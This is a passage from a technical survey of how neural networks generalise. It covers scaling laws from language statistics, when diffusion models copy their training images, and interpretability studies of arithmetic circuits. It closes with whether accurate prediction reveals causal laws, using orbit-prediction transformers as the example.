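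Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) extended this to words and word pieces in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measured how quickly correlations weaken with distance and how quickly longer contexts reduce uncertainty about the next token. From these two rates alone, they predicted how fast the loss of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models falls with more data, and the predictions closely matched training runs on short stories and Wikipedia. The match is strong evidence that language models use longer correlations as their data grow, but weaker evidence that they rebuild a tree of hidden symbols, because the calculation doesn't assume that the text has one.

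The comparison is looser for images. In the paper that introduced the model, Cagnetta and colleagues considered three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms reasonable for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Their formula then gives between 1,250 and 33,750 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But that range spans a factor of 27, and nobody has measured the number of synonyms in photographs.

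Context-free rules describe most, but not all, of the syntax of natural languages. Speakers also use some rules far more often than others, and many rules are recursive, so a phrase can contain another phrase of the same type. But all the grammars above have a fixed number of levels. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) defends a similar limit on the grounds that human working memory rarely allows deep nesting.

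Recursion may change how learning proceeds. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) trained small transformers on recursive grammars and found that the models learned all parts of a grammar in parallel rather than in stages. Their models predicted every token, while Cagnetta and Wyart's predicted only the last, and no theory yet covers both cases. Even models that performed well had trouble with deeply nested strings, which are rare in the training data.

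The same data can fit both a hierarchical grammar and a simpler rule without a hierarchy. Cagnetta and Wyart cite experiments in which neither transformers nor an older type of language model consistently learned the hierarchical grammar from such data.

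## When a generative model learns the rule and when it copies its training data

Image generators routinely produce pictures that resemble no single training image. This is surprising because a model that reproduces its training set has the lowest training loss, so longer training should lead any sufficiently large network to copy its data.

### Why a perfect denoiser only returns training images

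When a diffusion model estimates the noise in an image, it is in effect estimating the clean image, because subtracting the noise from the noisy image leaves the clean one. Let x be a training image and y the same image with random noise of strength σ added to every pixel. Under squared-error loss, the best estimate of x given y is the average of all clean images that could have produced y, each weighted by its probability given y.

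Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain what happens if a network learns this perfectly from a finite training set x₁, …, x_n. Leaving out a rescaling of the images, the average is

D(y) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_nx_n,

where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)) and the weights add up to 1. Training images close to y get more weight, and the nearest one dominates when there is little noise.

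At each step of generation, the program moves the noisy image slightly towards D(y) and lowers σ. Suppose that images have a single pixel, that the training set contains one black image (−1) and one white image (+1), and that the pixel is now at 0.2. At σ = 1, the white image has a weight of 60% and D(y) is about 0.2, so the pixel hardly moves. At σ = 0.5, its weight is 83% and D(y) is 0.66. At σ = 0.2, its weight is over 99.99%. Each step towards white also raises the weight of the white image, which strengthens the pull, so the pixel ends up at +1. The same feedback occurs with millions of pixels and images, and the result is always a training image.

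A diffusion model can produce something new only if it has not fully minimised its training loss. This does not explain why the new images from a model trained on faces look like faces rather than noise.

### Stopping before copying begins

One explanation is that training usually ends before the model starts copying. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

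In networks with about 4 million weights, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per training image, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. By these figures, a network with fewer than about 330 training images starts copying before its image quality levels off. With more images, copying starts after quality levels off, and the time between the two grows with the size of the training set.

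Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so that the network trained on each image equally often whatever the size of the set. The time until copying still grew in proportion to the number of images, so the delay isn't simply due to each image appearing less often in a larger set. They attribute it to the shape of the function D, which has a smooth part that is nearly the same for any large sample of faces, and sharp features around each training image. Gradient descent fits the smooth part first. A network too small to represent the sharp features never copies, however long it trains.

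Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same pattern in image models with about 500 million weights. After 262,144 training steps, the model with the largest training set (16,384 images) copied 1% of its output from that set, while models with smaller sets copied all of theirs. When they stopped training the model with the largest set just as copying began, it produced no copies, and its images were closer to the full photo collection than at any other time in training. In a text diffusion model, the training time before copying began also grew in proportion to the amount of training data. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a similar experiment with Stable Diffusion v2.1, a widely used image generator. Fine-tuning it far past the point where copying began doubled the average similarity between generated images and their nearest training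 images.

Stopping training early prevents copying, but the network may not have learned the rule by then. When Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model on a moderate amount of data generated by a hidden grammar, it began to copy after learning only the lowest-level rules. With more data, it learned the whole grammar before it began to copy.

### What the network can't compute

Kamb and Ganguli offer a different explanation, which applies even if training runs to the end. In a convolutional network, each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. They worked out the best possible denoiser under this restriction. It is the same weighted average as before, except that each pixel has its own weights, which depend on how closely the patch around it matches patches in the training images. Distant pixels can therefore take their values from different training images. Because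 the network also applies the same filters at every position, a patch from one place in a training image can turn up somewhere else. The generated image is a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally.

In the simplest example, the training set consists of one all-black and one all-white image, and the patches are 3 by 3 pixels. The restricted denoiser can produce any black-and-white image in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it, such as an image of horizontal stripes at least two pixels thick. The number of such images grows exponentially with image size, even though the training set contains only two images.

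Kamb and Ganguli's theory predicts individual images. When their formula and a trained convolutional network started from the same noise, the formula typically accounted for 89% to 96% of the variation in the network's pixel values, depending on the network and the dataset. It also predicted mistakes such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation, each pixel depends on a patch less than about five pixels wide, so different parts of a garment form without information about how many legs or sleeves it already has.

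A network can produce this kind of novelty without having learned what makes a picture of trousers correct. But the theory fits less well for networks that also use attention, which can relate distant parts of an image. For one such network the figure was 77%, compared with 48% for a perfect copier. Kamb and Ganguli observed that this network often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic.

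Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, dispute that the restriction comes from the network's design. They studied the best linear denoiser, in which each output pixel is a weighted sum of all the input pixels. It relied on neighbourhoods similar to those in deep networks, because nearby pixels in photographs are correlated. On specialised collections of images, the neighbourhoods looked very different. A formula based on these correlations matched a deep network's estimates better than earlier expert-designed formulas did. If they are right, networks learn from the data which pixels are relevant to each other, but learning correlations between pixels is still far from learning a rule about legs.

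### Networks that agree with each other

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model depends on the particular images in its training set. They trained pairs of networks on separate sets of faces and gave both networks the same starting noise. Networks trained on up to 100 images each reproduced their training images, and those trained on 1,000 produced distorted versions of them. With 100,000 images each, both networks produced nearly the same face, which was in neither training set.

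Favero and colleagues repeated the comparison during training with only 2,048 faces per network. The two networks produced nearly identical images until copying began, and then each network's images became more like its own training set. The networks could therefore agree without the large training sets used in the earlier experiment, as long as training stopped before copying began.

Agreement rules out copying, but two networks with the same inductive bias can agree on a wrong answer. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found signs of such a bias in their networks, which removed noise by keeping wave-like patterns that follow the contours in an image. The networks partly kept these patterns even on artificial images for which this was not the best method. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports this account for convolutional networks but not for transformers. Wang and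 colleagues cite research that attributes much of the agreement to averages and correlations of pixel values, which are almost the same in any two large samples of faces.

### How much large models copy

Copying is hard to measure because a good model's output should resemble its training data. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) applied an established test for copying to 24 image generators that copied almost nothing, and it flagged ten of them. A model that concentrates on typical images would produce pictures close to the training images even if it had not been trained on them. Majhi and Bagchi therefore mix the training images with comparable images that the model wasn't trained on and shuffle the labels "training" and "unseen" many times. They count a model as copying only if its output is closer to the real training set than to nearly all of the shuffled ones.

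Researchers trained small diffusion models on different numbers of CIFAR-10 photographs for 100,000 steps and generated 500 images from each model. With 100 training images, 483 of the 500 generated images were copies. The number of copies fell to 103 with 500 training images, two with 1,000 and none with 50,000. Training one of the 1,000-image models for three times as long raised its number of copies to 24.

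Majhi and Bagchi also examined 61 images that earlier researchers had identified as memorised by Stable Diffusion v1.4. They confirmed 36, using a method that keeps the expected share of false positives to at most 5%. This is weak evidence of how often the model copies in general, because the 61 images were selected for earlier signs of copying.

A common test for copying in language models gives the model 50 tokens from a training document and checks whether it continues with the next 50, as described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that shorter passages can be misleading. Given the preceding text, OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the Wikipedia passages in its training data. It also did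 so for about 1.8% of comparable passages that were not in the data, so about a quarter of the apparent copying was ordinary prediction.

The same comparison can reveal memorisation that never appears in the output. For 50-token passages from books, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B gave unseen text a probability of at most 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. A training passage counts as memorised if its probability is higher than that limit. A passage at the limit has an average loss of only 1.4 to 1.8 bits per token, but nobody could sample often enough to see the model write it.

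*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering two entire copyrighted books, almost word for word, from a commercial language model. In most of the other attempts, the output matched at least part of the first chapter and then often diverged from the book.

Large language models can't memorise all their training data because they don't have the space. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with one billion weights could store 3.6 billion bits, or 0.036 bits per token if it were trained on 100 billion tokens. That is far too little to reproduce the whole text but enough to store some passages in full. When Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger datasets, the models memorised until this capacity was full and only then began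 to generalise.

### A rule that researchers can check

A model that doesn't copy may still have missed the rule, and for faces or books nobody can write the rule down to check. The rule can be checked in the 36-pixel images that Wang and colleagues used, where every group must have an even count. They considered the rule learned once more than 90% of generated images were valid, and copying to have started once more than 10% were training images. The table shows results for their main diffusion network, with 4,096 training images.

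| Pixels per group | Possible valid groups | Groups in the training images | Steps to learn the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 73,728 | about 1,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 49,152 | about 10,000 |
| 4 | 8 | 36,864 | about 100,000 |
| 6 | 32 | 24,576 | about 100,000, in two of three runs |
| 9 | 256 | 16,384 | not within a million |
| 12 | 2,048 | 12,288 | not within a million |
| 18 | 131,072 | 8,192 | not within a million |

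The start of copying hardly depended on the rule. With N training images, it came after about

35 × N^1.14

steps, or roughly 460,000 steps for 4,096 images. Small groups leave plenty of time between learning the rule and copying. With groups of six, the two processes compete. The network started copying before it learned the rule when it had 1,024 or 2,048 images, but it could learn the rule with 4,096 or more. In the one unsuccessful run with 4,096 images, copying increased while the network was still producing many invalid images. Larger networks learned the rule sooner but also copied sooner, and even the largest failed with groups of nine, as one would expect from how little parity shows up in the gradient.

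Wang and colleagues also generated images from the same 2,000 noise patterns throughout training. The outputs became valid at almost the same time, but copying began at different times for different noise patterns. Even the new valid images were becoming more similar to training images before exact copying began, so the change from inventing to copying was gradual.

GPT-style next-token networks went through the same two stages, but much faster. With 4,096 images, the formula for when they start copying gives about 6,700 steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that diffusion networks are slower because noise changes each training image every time it is used, whereas next-token networks train on the same sequences repeatedly. The stages don't always come in this order. On tasks such as modular addition, networks can fit their training data long before they generalise.

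### Does recombination count as learning the rule?

With groups of six, there are 32⁶ (about 1.07 billion) valid images, and a network learned to produce them from 4,096 examples. But Wang and colleagues found that nearly all the valid groups in the new images had already occurred in the training data, so the network had mostly combined familiar groups in new ways.

This finding is hard to interpret because, as the table shows, the training images contain nearly every valid group for sizes up to 12. At those sizes, even a network that had learned parity perfectly would have almost no new groups to produce. Most valid groups are missing from the training data only when the group size is 18 or more, and the networks then did little better than chance on groups they hadn't seen. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a network computes parity or stores a list of 32 valid groups.

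A network that memorised the 32 groups and one that found the parity rule would both have learned the distribution, because the list predicts new images as well as the rule does, as with the table of four-bit strings. The network also had to learn where the groups are and that they vary independently, since it was given neither fact. So recombining groups counts as generalisation to new samples, but it isn't evidence that the network found the parity rule. A better test would leave some valid groups out of every training image and check whether the network still produces them.

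Wang and colleagues' other experiments provide better evidence that networks learn rules. In one, every image had to have exactly K white pixels out of 36. For K = 18, there are about 9.1 billion valid images, and 13% of random images are valid. From 4,096 examples, diffusion networks learned this kind of rule within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, long before copying began. Any pattern of six pixels can occur in a valid image, so a list of valid groups would not help, and the network has to take the whole image into account.

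This rule covers all 36 pixels, yet it is about as easy to learn as parity in groups of two or three, because the difficulty depends on how the pixels combine. The network needs only the total, a simple sum, to correct a wrong count, but to correct a wrong parity it needs the product of all the other pixels in the group, with black and white coded as −1 and +1.

The group also trained networks on 6 by 6 Sudoku grids, in which every row, column and block must contain each of six symbols once. There are 720 possible rows, but six rows chosen independently at random form a valid grid only about twice in ten billion tries. Even so, a substantial share of the grids the networks generated were both valid and new, although the networks were less accurate than on the simpler rules. They learned to produce valid rows before valid columns. A network that had memorised all 720 rows would still need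 to learn which rows can go together, whereas the parity images allow any combination of valid groups.

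## Whether trained networks contain algorithms or collections of heuristics

The parity images couldn't show whether the networks had learned the rule or a list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, try to answer such questions by examining a network's weights and the activity of its units.

In *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), Zach Furman hypothesizes that deep learning works because it is a feasible search for short programs that explain the data. He uses "program" to mean a solution built from small parts, as in compositional sparsity. Solomonoff induction is the ideal form of this search, and Furman suspects that gradient descent reaches similar programs by building them up gradually. He notes that many researchers at leading AI companies already believe some version of this hypothesis.

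If he is right, networks often learn the rule behind their data. The main alternative is that they contain large collections of heuristics, partial rules that each work on some range of inputs and fail outside it.

### Addition on a circle

Furman's main example comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues. Their *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reverse-engineered a small one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

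The network had learned to add angles. Suppose the numbers from 0 to P − 1 are spread around a circle, and let w = 2πk/P be the angle between one number and the next, where k is a whole number. The network represents a number *a* by cos(wa) and sin(wa), its position on the circle. It combines two positions with the standard identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).

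It then gives every possible answer *c* the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct remainder.

For example, on a 12-hour clock face with k = 1, each hour is 30°. To add 9 and 5, we use the angles 270° for 9 (cosine 0, sine −1) and 150° for 5 (cosine −0.87, sine 0.5). The identities give a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2, which is the correct answer.

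The answer 2 scores 1 on this circle, but 1 and 3 both score 0.87, so a little noise could produce a mistake. A second circle with k = 5, where each hour is 150°, makes the answer more reliable:

| Candidate answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
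| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The evidence for this account is unusually complete. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's own scores. Of the 512 units in the main processing layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single value of k, and replacing their activity with the formula didn't change the network's accuracy. Removing the five key frequencies from the scores reduced performance to chance, whereas removing all the others lowered the loss by 70%. The remaining activity was therefore noise and not a second method.

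The researchers also tracked how the method formed. The network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the circular method, while its loss on unseen pairs hardly changed. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorised answers acted as noise that hampered the general method. Performance on unseen pairs jumped when weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks without weight decay or some similar pressure never generalised.

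This is strong evidence that gradient descent can find a method that nobody put into the data. It doesn't show that the method works outside the training range, because the network has a separate token for each of the 113 numbers and had to learn where each one belongs on the circles. It has no tokens for other numbers, so it can't be tested on them.

### Edges, board states and shared representations

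Furman's second example is InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah and colleagues examined in 2020. Units in its early layers respond to edges and textures, and later units combine these into parts of objects. A unit that responds to dog heads gets strong input from units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The same edge detectors help detect wheels, faces and buildings, much as different parts of a program call the same routine.

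Another well-known case is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from its internal activity. When they edited that activity to change the state of a square, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match. The editing matters more than the reading, because a network can contain information it never uses.

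Furman also points out that different networks tend to develop similar internal representations. A simple linear transformation can often convert the activity of one image network into that of another with a different design. He takes this as a sign that the networks are finding the same effective programs. But he concedes that gradient descent may instead lead networks to the same solutions, whether or not those are the best ones. One would also expect similar representations if networks trained on similar data learned the same heuristics, so this evidence doesn't show which account is right.

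### Many narrow rules

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four of them answer short problems such as 226 − 68. The largest, Llama 3 70B, has 70 billion weights.

In the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, they found that about 200 units in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the units there, were enough to produce correct answers. Most of these units respond to simple patterns, such as an even first number. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of the answers in that range. If the correct answer is 158, no single unit is enough to select it, but many small contributions together can be. For example, the range from 150 to 180 contains 31 numbers. A rule for results ending in 8 would narrow these to three,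 and a rule for results between 130 and 160 would then leave only 158.

Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important units to at least one type of heuristic. They then removed the units of each type in turn. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on the problems that type should cover, and by less on other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems because other heuristics also supported the right answer.

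The model's mistakes are also consistent with its using a collection of heuristics. On average, more heuristics matched the problems it got wrong than the problems it got right, but their total support for the correct answer was slightly lower. In Pythia 6.9B, a model with public snapshots from different stages of training, the heuristics accumulated gradually. They were already the main source of correct answers in the earliest snapshot that was good at arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that one method had replaced another, which did happen in modular addition.

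"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the language models it studied neither memorise sums nor follow a robust algorithm. It also cites a separate study that found many heuristics in a network trained to predict Othello moves. So a network can have a usable internal representation of the board and still work out the position using many partial rules.

### Circles in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a different conclusion from largely the same models. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. These models represent each number as a position on a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 encodes the last digit, so 7, 17 and 27 share a position on it. The line encodes rough size. The line and circles together form a kind of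 helix.

To check that the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark altered the representations of numbers during calculations. For example, one could give GPT-J the problem 12 + 30, replace its internal representation of 12 with the one the helix formula produces for 45, and measure how much the score for the new answer, 75, rises. At its most effective point in the network, the formula had about 86% of the effect of inserting the model's real representation, compared with 37% for a polynomial with the same number of terms. Removing the helix from the representation did about as much damage as removing the whole representation.

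Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how GPT-J adds two numbers. Attention copies the numbers to the end of the problem, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the helices for the two original numbers, so they only hypothesise that it uses trigonometric identities. Their evidence is therefore much stronger for circular representations than for an algorithm that adds angles. They also accept that the models may use other methods too, and the helix explained Llama's behaviour less well than that of the other two models.

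The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A unit that reads the last digit of a sum from the sum's circular representation would be active whenever the sum ends in a particular digit, such as 8. Nikankin and colleagues would count this unit as a heuristic, because they classify units by the problems that activate them, but it could also carry out one of the last steps of an algorithm. They accept that circular features matter but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism.

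In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported finding a mixture of algorithms and heuristics when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another determined the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, using what amounts to a memorised table of one-digit sums, and only 95 fits both results. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which did not match what the tracing showed.

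### When heuristics add up to an algorithm

A rough estimate of a sum and the sum's last digit together determine the sum if the estimate is never off by more than 4, because any nine consecutive numbers include at most one with a given last digit. Neither is enough alone. This method takes 100 facts about last digits and a way of estimating, whereas a table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries. School addition also relies on memorised one-digit sums. Finding lookup tables or partial rules in a network is therefore not evidence against an algorithm, because such parts can make up an algorithm if they combine reliably for every input.

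An algorithm should also cover new cases without many new parts. School addition handles numbers of any length with the same 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. A model that relies on units for results between 150 and 180 needs other units for other ranges, so its list of rules would have to grow as the numbers get larger. Neither study of arithmetic could test this properly, because both used only numbers that the models treat as single tokens. Both note that models processing each digit separately may work differently.

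A program can also use the same part for many purposes, whereas separately learned tricks would each work only in their own setting. Anthropic's tracing provides some of the best evidence of such reuse. The component that handles a 6 plus a 9 was also active when Claude had to predict the end time of an observation in a table of astronomical measurements, and when it had to supply the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for a 9 plus a 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model used addition to find it.

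These are individual examples, and Anthropic's researchers stress that their diagrams describe only part of what happens in the model. Still, unrelated tricks for different kinds of text would be unlikely to share a component that works this way.

Removing components is less informative. If a network fails without some unit, it needs that unit, but the failure doesn't reveal what the unit computes. If the network still works, it may have a backup. The overlap that Nikankin and colleagues found could mean that the model has a loose collection of rules or an orderly method with several noisy copies of each part.

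Replacing components with a formula is a stricter test, because it fails if the researchers have misunderstood what the components do. The modular addition network lost no accuracy under this test. In GPT-J, when Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to the 4,587 most important units with values from their formulas, the model performed about 75% as well as it did with the real inputs to those units. Heuristics that the formulas don't describe could account for the difference.

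### The same picture from two networks

A network can have disorderly internals even if its output is correct for every possible input. Kumar, Clune and colleagues showed this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), using networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Each internal unit's activity across all pixels also forms a picture, so the researchers could look at every step of the computation.

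Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull. One came from Picbreeder, a project in which people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The other learned the finished picture by gradient descent. The evolved network built the skull from orderly parts, but the trained one was what the researchers call fractured and entangled. A fractured network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms. In an entangled network, things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing hair colour in an image generator also alters the leaves in the background.

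When the group varied individual weights, changes to the orderly networks were far more likely to alter the picture in a meaningful way. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent on all observed data and still give different results when somebody intervenes.

Kumar and colleagues worry that large models have the same flaw. If a model used separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, a better method learned in one subject wouldn't help in the other. The model would also generalise poorly where training data are sparse, including at the edge of human knowledge.

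The skull network is weak evidence for this, as Kumar and colleagues partly acknowledge by calling such networks an analogy for large models. Sharing parts between tasks would do little for a network that draws only one picture, whereas a language model has to add in thousands of settings. One large model did reuse its component for adding a 6 and a 9 across tasks. The experiment also doesn't show that gradient descent is the cause, because the evolved network grew from smaller ones and had no fixed target. The group suspects that the problem may be optimising for a single fixed goal, whatever the training method.

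### Objections to the program hypothesis

In the comments on Furman's post, one reader objected that he should speak of simple functions instead of short programs. The reader argued that a table of sums and the circular method generalise equally well if they give the same answers everywhere, so generalisation depends on the function. Furman replied that gradient descent adjusts the weights of a particular implementation rather than the function directly, and that two networks with identical outputs can have different gradients and so learn different things next. The two skull networks support his reply, since they produced the same picture but changing their weights altered it in very different ways.

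The reply depends on a notion of "program" that nobody has yet defined for networks. One can gradually change the weights of a network that runs one program until it runs another, with no obvious point where the first becomes the second. Furman regards this as one of the main unsolved problems for his hypothesis. Until someone solves it, researchers can recognise clear cases such as modular addition, but they can't measure how much of a large model consists of programs.

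Another reader, whose doctoral work was on program synthesis, thought the post said little more than that programs are fancy curves. Furman answered that he was claiming the reverse, that a method that looks like generic curve fitting behaves like a search for simple programs. The reader found this unsurprising. He expected networks to resemble living things, with many separate parts but also many fragile connections between them, and their solutions to be fairly simple but not the simplest. His description fits the arithmetic results better than either a clean program or a list of heuristics does.

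A reader raised a more damaging objection, that there are rules gradient descent can't find. The reader recalled an experiment in which a network had to make several easy judgements about images and report the parity of the answers. The network stopped learning at about four judgements unless it was told the individual answers, in which case it could manage up to 20. Furman agreed that gradient descent differs from the ideal search here, and added that it can't find pseudorandom functions either, even though these have short programs. This concession narrows his hypothesis to short programs that training can build up in steps.

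One commenter also pointed out that a network's design and training on altered copies of images affect how well it generalises. These choices should matter less if networks have a universal preference for simple programs. The gains that Teney and colleagues obtained by changing the activation function are further evidence that design matters, so such a preference can be only part of the explanation.

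### Whether the clean cases are typical

Modular addition was a favourable case because it has a neat mathematical solution and the training set covered nearly a third of all possible questions. Even so, Nanda and colleagues needed extensive manual work to understand one layer of one small network. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that an exact analysis is harder for other kinds of modular arithmetic, because not all of them have a neat solution.

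The circular method survives changes to the network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), networks whose weights could take only two or three values learned similar methods, although these networks were no easier to interpret than ordinary ones. But networks don't always converge on one program, even on this task. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a study in which some small transformers learned a different procedure for modular addition, which its discoverers named "Pizza" to distinguish it from the "Clock" method above.

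Furman accepts that such clear results are very rare and that large models look much messier. He compares this to a 2017 study in which researchers applied neuroscience methods to a chip that ran arcade games. They measured and disabled individual transistors but couldn't work out how the chip functioned, even though it was running programs. He thinks large networks may also run programs that researchers can't yet read. He also thinks strong constraints, such as the heavy weight decay in the modular addition experiment, happened to make the programs in a few networks readable.

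The comparison shows that a messy network doesn't necessarily rely on heuristics, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any messy network could contain a hidden program. Weight decay also helped create the modular addition program, in addition to making it readable. Small examples can't show whether the training of large models favors such programs strongly enough to produce them, so that question remains open.

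The models in the arithmetic studies date from 2021 to 2024, and Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of other sizes may learn other algorithms. In both studies, the models had to answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. A model that writes out a long addition digit by digit carries out an algorithm in its written steps, even if it finds each digit with a lookup table or a collection of heuristics.

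## Whether accurate prediction shows that the underlying law was learned

Different processes can produce the same distribution, as the two coin-tossing sources of even strings do. Such processes can produce different distributions once someone interferes with them.

Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they agree 80% of the time. In one process that does this, a coin toss sets X, and Y then copies X with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the opposite value. In another, the coin sets Y, and X does the copying. Both produce this table:

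| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

An exact model of either process achieves the lowest possible loss, 1.72 bits per pair. Suppose someone forces X to be 1, an intervention written as do(X = 1). If X causes Y, then Y is 1 with probability 0.8. If Y causes X, forcing X does not affect Y, so the probability stays at 0.5.

No amount of passively collected data can distinguish the two processes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, note that the joint distribution of two variables doesn't in general determine which one causes the other. An experiment can determine this, because forcing X to 1 in 100 trials would make Y equal 1 about 80 times if X causes Y, but about 50 times if Y causes X.

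A next-token model trained on pairs in which X comes before Y will predict Y = 1 with probability 0.8 whenever X = 1, even if someone set X by hand. When X is set by hand, that prediction is right if X causes Y and wrong if Y causes X, but the model's loss on the original distribution is as low as possible in both cases.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

Language models face the same problem with text that their training source never produces. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, trained a transformer on strings such as aaabbb, which follow two rules: the number of a's equals the number of b's, and no a comes after a b. They then gave the network openings that break the second rule, such as abaa, and checked whether it still followed the first, in this case by adding two b's. Since the source never produces abaa,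 the loss doesn't depend on how the network continues it.

The trained network made the numbers equal in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 runs, while an untrained one never did. The group also trained two other models, one with helpful extra examples and one with misleading ones. All three had the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they followed the first rule. The 43.7% rate must therefore come from the transformer's inductive bias.

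This problem remains in real text, even though almost any opening has some small probability. If one text in a million contains a certain kind of prompt, a model whose continuations are 10 bits worse on that prompt has an average loss only 0.00001 bits higher per text. Reizinger and colleagues proved a result of this kind about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In a standard theoretical setting, a distribution with this ability and one without it can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence.

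### From orbits to forces

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict the planets' positions very accurately. Newton later derived the ellipses from laws of motion and gravity that also apply to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns something like Newton's laws.

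They simulated ten million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets had stopped moving.

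The researchers then fine-tuned the network, meaning that they continued its training on a new task, to output the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives the size of this force as

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already relied on these quantities should need few examples. But after training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

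When the test was repeated on 10,000 simulated systems, symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the predictions, produced a different formula for each of five samples of systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

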